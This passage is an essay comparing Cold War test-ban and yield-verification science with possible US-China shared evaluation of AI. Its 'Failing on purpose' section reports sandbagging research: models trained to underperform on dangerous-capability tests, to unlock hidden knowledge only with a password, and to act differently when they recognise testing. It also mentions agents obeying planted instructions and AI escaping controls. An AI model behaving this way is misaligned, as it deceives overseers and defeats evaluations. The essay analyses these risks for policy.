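The Soviet delegation proposed a worldwide network of 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of underground explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, which could identify the same share of explosions of five kilotons or more (Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). This was partly a bargain, and Scoville's article for the CIA, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, described several of the technical agreements as reflecting Soviet political concessions.

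The conference helped to slow the race for a while. The day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. All three nuclear powers hurried through a large series of tests first, but from November they stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. This long halt makes it unlikely that the talks had the opposite effect, as some Western experts feared. Time's *The Atom* reported that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had passed on their theory that Soviet scientists learned in Geneva how far behind they were and lost interest in stopping.

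New data called the agreed findings into question in less than five months. In October 1958 the United States conducted several more underground tests. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials that the data from these tests were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The new data suggested that small explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed and would therefore be harder to distinguish from earthquakes.

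When the scientists met again in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines about the same measurements. The Soviet side left out some of the smaller explosions and the readings from stations at certain distances. Barth gives the formula each side then fitted to the data.

| | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| **Magnitude of an explosion of Y kilotons** | 3.65 + log Y | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| **Magnitude at 1 kiloton** | 3.65 | 4.2 |
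| **Earthquakes a year above that magnitude** | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the scientists were arguing about small explosions, where the data were poorest and cheating would be hardest to detect.

They also argued about whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. American theorists calculated that the cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a Soviet scientist suggested that it might even strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, defended the American theory, as did opponents of a ban. An American experiment in 1966 confirmed the effect, weakening the signal by a factor of about 70.

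In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The experts' August 1958 report gave supporters of a full ban a strong argument, but its later failure helped opponents more. The experts might have avoided this by asking for more test data before agreeing on thresholds, but that would have delayed the halt in testing.

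### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet scientists did much better with a narrower question thirty years later. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two sides could not agree on how to measure yields. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred distant seismographs.

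In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. Wellerstein notes that after Bikini, the United States did not invite Soviet observers to another nuclear test until the late 1980s. This time the observers brought instruments, and both governments could compare the two methods of measurement on the same explosions while keeping their bomb designs secret. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

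The experiment settled an argument about cheating, and it succeeded partly because its aims were modest. Both governments had already promised to respect the 150-kiloton limit, neither had to give up a weapon, and an explosion of that size is far easier to detect than one of a single kiloton.

### Did the scientists matter, or only the leaders?

One objection is that leaders use joint evaluations only after they have decided to slow down, so the science has little effect on the decision. The test ban is the strongest evidence for this. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. That removed the technical obstacle, but governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. The Soviet decisions of 1985 also support the objection, since the leadership approved space weapons that its own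 experts considered a remote prospect.

Political will was not enough either. Eisenhower and Khrushchev both seem to have wanted a full test ban, but the dispute over small explosions helped prevent one. At Reykjavik Gorbachev wanted deep cuts but refused them because of SDI, the planned American missile shield. Fourteen months later he signed a treaty even though SDI continued. He probably changed his position partly because he had become confident that Soviet missiles could defeat a shield, and partly because he had come to understand that Reagan would not give it up.

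A technical answer seems to help most when some leaders already want restraint but are losing the argument to people who say restraint is too dangerous. Lasers were easier to judge than the bombing of a battleship, because physicists could calculate the main limits without a war or access to the rival's secrets. It also helped that many of the scientists who judged SDI did not depend on the programme for their careers, whereas both services at the 1921 trials had a stake in the result.

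Cooperation may have mattered less than the evaluations themselves. The Velikhov commission and the American Physical Society reached similar conclusions separately, and the Corona satellites corrected American estimates of the missile gap without Soviet help. Contact between the scientists probably mattered most for trust, since a Soviet leader had more reason to believe a missile shield would fail when American physicists were saying so too.

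## Could shared evaluation of AI slow the race now?

Shared evaluation would probably slow the race for AI systems that governments overrate and speed it up for systems they have neglected. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss how they test AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure of their own progress. Neither step tests what AI would do in a war. Such a test would be hard to arrange, because each side would have to show enough to convince the other without giving away the system or its weaknesses.

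### A joint test in the worked example

In the earlier example, two states each decide whether to spend 10 on a weapon with a 10% chance of being decisive. Both build it, spending 20 in total. Suppose they could first run a free joint test of the weapon that was always right. There is a 90% chance that they would learn the weapon was useless, in which case neither would build it. Otherwise both would, so their expected total spending would fall from 20 to 2.

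If the weapon has only a 4% chance of working, neither state builds it without a test, because a state in the example builds only if it thinks the chance is above 5%. A perfect test gives them a 4% chance of learning that the weapon works, in which case both build it. Expected spending rises from 0 to 0.8, and both states are slightly worse off, because each pays for a weapon that the other also has.

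But the two states may be unable to leave the weapon untested. If one tested it in secret while the other did nothing, the first would have a 4% chance of gaining 190 (200 minus the 10 it would pay to build the weapon), or 7.6 on average. The other would lose 8 on average. Both are therefore tempted to test, and if both do so separately, they end up in the same position as after a joint test.

Real tests also give wrong results. Suppose a flawed test passes 90% of decisive weapons but also 20% of useless ones. The table shows the two states' expected combined spending.

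| Chance that the weapon works | No test | Perfect test | Flawed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 20 | 2 | 5.4 |
| **4%** | 0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

If the weapon has a 10% chance of working, the flawed test still saves most of the money. When the weapon fails the test, its estimated chance of working falls to 1.4%, and both states drop it. If the chance is 4% to begin with, the same test does harm. The weapon passes 23% of the time, and in about five out of six of those cases both states then build a weapon that is useless.

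A failed test stops a state from building the weapon only if the state believes the result. If a government thinks there is more than a one-in-twenty chance that the weapon works despite failing, it will build it anyway. When the stakes are this unequal, a joint test has to be very convincing to save any money. If the weapon passes, the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma and would need an agreed limit to avoid building it.

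Military AI probably includes systems of both kinds. A joint trial of targeting software against people who were hiding and using decoys might disappoint governments that expect a great deal from it, but it might also persuade skeptical officers that the software was worth buying. No one can test the largest claim, that a superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, until someone has built one.

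### When a warning speeds up a rival

A developer that reveals a danger in its own system also gives rivals evidence of its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. Outsiders can verify the danger and protect themselves against it. A rival laboratory cannot see how advanced the first one is, but it knows that advanced projects find such dangers more often.

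Suppose speeding up its research lowers the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 2 once it knows the danger is real, because an accident would hurt it too. Speeding up also adds 10 to its payoff if the first laboratory is advanced but still within reach, and nothing otherwise. The rival should speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the first laboratory is advanced, since (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. Ding calls this threshold u.

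If 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced (q = 0.6), and every laboratory that finds one publishes a warning, the rival will speed up every time. But laboratories can keep quiet, and neither kind would gain by warning if every warning provoked the rival. A warning is worth 2 (b) to the laboratory that issues it, before subtracting the effort of preparing it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 (K_H) and a less advanced one loses 2 (K_L).

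The model settles on a rate at which the rival sometimes speeds up. Ding first calculates how valuable a warning would have to be for laboratories to keep issuing warnings even if the rival always responded:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2) / 0.1 = 8

The rival speeds up after a warning with probability b / b†, or 2 / 8, which is one warning in four. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 1 from each warning and a less advanced one 0.5, leaving expected gains of 1 and 1.5 before the cost of preparing the warning. If that cost is spread evenly over a wide enough range, advanced laboratories that find a danger warn two-thirds as often as less advanced ones that do. Half of all warnings then come from advanced laboratories, and at that share the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

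With the same numbers, there can also be an outcome in which no laboratory warns, because each expects a warning to provoke its rival. Ding shows that a stricter rule about what the rival may reasonably believe eliminates this outcome, but a real industry could still get stuck in it.

Paying laboratories to publish warnings makes the side effect worse. If a warning were worth 4 instead of 2, laboratories would publish twice as many, and each would be twice as likely to provoke the rival, so the rival would speed up four times as often. Half of the warnings would still come from advanced laboratories, so a regulator who studied only the published warnings would not notice the change.

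Warnings can still reduce the overall risk of an accident, even if they make a rival hurry. Ding proves that they do when a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because it would not publish a warning that it expected to raise the risk. Outside rewards, such as publicity or subsidies, remove this guarantee.

A confidential channel to defenders helps more than a subsidy does. In Ding's numerical example, the chance that a public warning provokes the rival falls from 61% to 8% with the channel, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Ding assumes that confidential reports never leak.

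Ding starts from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model so that they could fix the flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work, but that programme had been running since February, and Ding says it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts quickly to news of progress. It reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about success in mathematics, not about a danger, so the episode supports only part of Ding's argument.

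In Ding's account, the rival speeds up because it thinks it can still catch up. If the lead looked too big to close, the news would discourage it. American and Chinese models are only months apart, so Ding's assumption fits their competition fairly well.

### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is the transparency-security trade-off. The information a state must reveal to reassure a rival may also help that rival attack or catch up. An agreement is possible only if inspections can expose cheating without endangering the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

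The trade-off is severe for AI. Inspectors can count missiles without acquiring any, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Test results can also be dangerous to share. If an army proved to a rival that its own targeting software failed in snow, the rival would be reassured but would also know to attack when it snowed.

Inspecting nuclear warheads poses a similar problem, and in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. The owner first secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead would make. Inspectors then send neutrons through the warhead and onto the detectors. A genuine warhead leaves the same count on every detector, so inspectors learn nothing about its design, while a fake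 leaves a visible pattern. To stop the owner from loading false patterns, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which warhead.

For AI, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model, and the tester could publish one of the test. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The two sides would then load both files into a sealed computer that each had inspected. The computer would run the test, report only the score they had agreed to release, and erase everything else. Neither side would see the other's file, and the fingerprints would show that nobody had swapped either one. Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a particular model gave particular answers without revealing the model, although producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

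Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and researchers have repeatedly broken into processors that were supposed to keep data secret from their owners. Either government would be reluctant to put its best military model in a machine that the other had helped to build. The method also cannot show that the tested model is the one the army will use, or the best one it has. A state could keep its strongest model out of the test, and a model is far easier to hide from inspectors than a missile.

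These methods keep a model's weights secret but don't hide its test score. If the score shows that the model can break into military networks, the rival has learned the most important fact about it. Knowing who is ahead can make rivals more or less careful, so a test that kept the weights perfectly secret could still make the race more dangerous.

### Failing on purpose

A sealed computer can prove that a model gave an answer, but not that the answer was the model's best. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues got language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on other tests. They also trained models to hide such knowledge until a user typed a password. A government could look weak by submitting a locked model and keeping the password, or look strong by training its model on the test questions. Training on the questions would be cheaper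 than Khrushchev's bluff about missiles and harder to detect.

Models may also behave differently in tests without anyone telling them to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", meaning models will more often recognise when someone is testing or training them. He also expects the main methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes both forecasts in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. These forecasts matter for military tests because a commander needs to know how a system will behave against a real enemy, and a model that can tell an exercise from a war may behave differently in each.

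Even a suspicion of this kind can make a test useless. Suppose that half of the decisive weapons that would have passed the flawed test from the table, which passes 90% of decisive weapons and 20% of useless ones, are now deliberately made to fail. A failed test then lowers the estimated chance of success only from 10% to 7.1%. That is still above 5%, so both states build whatever the result, and their joint spending rises from 5.4 back to 20. The same happens if neither government cheats but each believes that the other might.

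Testers can often recover a hidden ability by training the model further on examples of the task. But they must be allowed to change the model as well as query it, and a developer with military secrets has more reason to refuse.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if two governments took six months to agree on a test and run it, the newest models would by then be about 2.4 times as capable at cyber tasks as those they had set out to test. A developer can also improve a model after the test by training it further. Rivals would have to repeat their tests continually, so agreeing on a method would be more useful to them than any one result.

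### Sharing failures instead of scores

Governments could share data on their AI systems' failures and reliability, such as how often a system misidentifies a target or how an accident happened, without disclosing what those systems can do. Such data more often gives rivals a reason to slow down, whereas a high capability score gives them a reason to hurry. In the earlier model of a race for a prize of uncertain value, states take fewer risks when they think the prize is more likely to be worthless.

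But details of a failure can also help an enemy. A government would be foolish to reveal which camouflage defeats its drones. It has much less to lose by describing general problems with the technology, such as AI agents that take actions nobody ordered or officers who approve suggested targets without checking them. Its rival probably has the same problems, and an accident caused by either side could hurt both.

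Like the warnings in Ding's model, failure reports reveal progress as well as problems, because a laboratory usually discovers that its AI can escape its controls only after building one that can. A government that wanted its rival to relax could also report only its failures, so the rival might discount the reports. Data on reliability would be most convincing if both sides collected it in the same way, from similar tasks, and published the successes and failures together.

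### What the safety institutes have tried

Governments have come closest to shared evaluation of AI through an international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions.

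These exercises were about as easy as joint testing can be. The participants were friendly, and anyone could download the Llama model, so nobody had to reveal a secret. Even these partners had to work to get comparable results, so rivals with secret systems would find it much harder. China does not belong to the network, and the exercises did not measure military value.

The US government has also evaluated Chinese models without China's help. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was far ahead. The finding may be accurate, but a Chinese official would have been more likely to believe it if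 Chinese experts had helped choose the tests.

Like the satellite photographs that corrected estimates of the missile gap, one-sided evaluation does not need the rival's consent. But it works only while Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and it reveals little about what the Chinese army has built with them.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, and their leaders agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The governments then had no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026, when they agreed to set up a regular dialogue during President Trump's visit to China in May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Rivals can agree on that goal more easily than on restraining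 their own armed forces.

China and the United States held their first session of talks on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another session in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did not say what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

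A channel for reporting AI accidents to a rival could be valuable even if the two sides never test anything together. Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar of international security at Tsinghua University, warns that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that. But the confidential channel in Ding's model works because the rival does not see the report, and here the rival receives it. If a government admits that its AI accidentally broke into a foreign network, it also reveals that its AI can do so. Governments will therefore probably report accidents that they fear could lead to war, but keep quiet about smaller ones that both sides could have learned from.

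Bessent outlined the plan for the November session in a speech on the 10th. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. That exchange is the part of the talks closest to shared evaluation, but it concerns models in general, not weapons, and sharing practices is a smaller step than sharing results. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow AI development. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

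Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone that steers itself through the last part of its flight, while the second might cover only decisions such as starting a bombing campaign.

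The narrower reading of the promise would require little change, since neither government is known to want AI to start a war by itself. What the broader reading would require depends on what "involved" means. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved, but may not be using much judgement. Neither side could check that the other was keeping either version of the promise, because outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In the same week, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

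### The case for small steps

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects the views of several Chinese scholars who argued in May that the talks should stay modest. Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower work, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI and joint or parallel exercises between the two countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on evaluation methods and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She insisted that these be mutual, because China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had written. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted the two countries to turn the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons into detailed procedures for assessing risks, but thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

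Parallel exercises seem the most promising of these ideas. Each country could run the same scenario on its own systems and report only what it learned about the testing method. One scenario might test whether officers notice when software gives them false information about an attack. Neither side would have to give the other access to its models, and both would get practice at a test they might later run together.

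Starting small carries two risks. Leaders can point to a modest dialogue as progress while their armed forces go on racing. A developer can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its own progress towards that ability. The second risk is easier to manage, because governments can share a procedure, such as how many attempts a model gets and how independent experts grade them, without sharing the questions.

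The first argument is harder to answer. An exchange of methods would not by itself cancel any weapons, and the experts' talks of 1958 show how an early agreement can break down when new data arrive. But the successful yield measurements of 1988 dealt with one narrow technical question, and modest exchanges are the only kind that both governments have said they want. They would do most good if they led to tests of specific military claims before either side spent heavily on the basis of those claims.

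### Can rivals agree on a yardstick?

Companies have moved faster than governments in comparing their progress. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of how well each generation of its models predicts text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that AI companies use this measure, along with others, to set common limits on development. A company would promise not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

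A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average, over many tokens, of

−log(probability that the model gave to the correct token)

so a better model has a lower number. Using natural logarithms, as AI researchers usually do, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

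The measure has advantages as a common yardstick. A company can report it without revealing how it built a model, and many older tests are now so easy that they no longer show differences between the best models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as they have improved at prediction.

The figures can't be compared directly because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 84. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens, its average loss per token, which determines its perplexity, is 0.70. If the other uses 150 tokens, its average is 0.56. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right,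 because companies could measure per word or per character instead. But the disagreement in the test-ban talks also looked technical, and each side favoured the formula that suited its government.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that prediction is a poor basis for a limit. Prediction covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. Much recent progress has come from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems.

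*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o 127 on a general measure of ability that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

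Kaplan had two further objections. A company could very easily get under the limit by changing its training so that a model looked worse at prediction without being less capable. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that do things their developers did not intend. He also wants companies to track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

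The first two objections are strong against a limit based on prediction alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan's preferred measures can fail too, because a finished model may recognise a test and underperform. A model may be less able to distort a measure taken before reinforcement learning, even if the company can. Davidmanheim similarly argues that prediction is harder to game than most plausible measures unless someone deliberately sabotages it. Using both kinds of measure would at least mean that a cheat had to get past two different tests.

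Even a measure that nobody could game would slow only part of the race. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies held at a limit would keep inventing better ways to train models, so they could leap ahead when the limit was lifted. He would rather cap the computing power they use. That might be easier to check, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but better methods would still let companies do more with the same computers.

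The two companies' disclosures so far fall short of shared evaluation, because each company measured its own models and no outsider checked the results. Still, the companies are fierce rivals, and one answered the other's disclosure with its own within twelve days. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but published them because he thought shared safety measures were urgent.

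A shared measure like this reduces rivals' uncertainty about each other. It could stop a company or a government from imagining a gap that does not exist, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. But if it showed that the race was close, it could make both sides hurry. No Chinese company has joined the exchange, so it does not yet cover the rivalry that worries governments most. The measure is how well a model predicts text, and a defence ministry can learn very little from that about whether the model would help to win a war.
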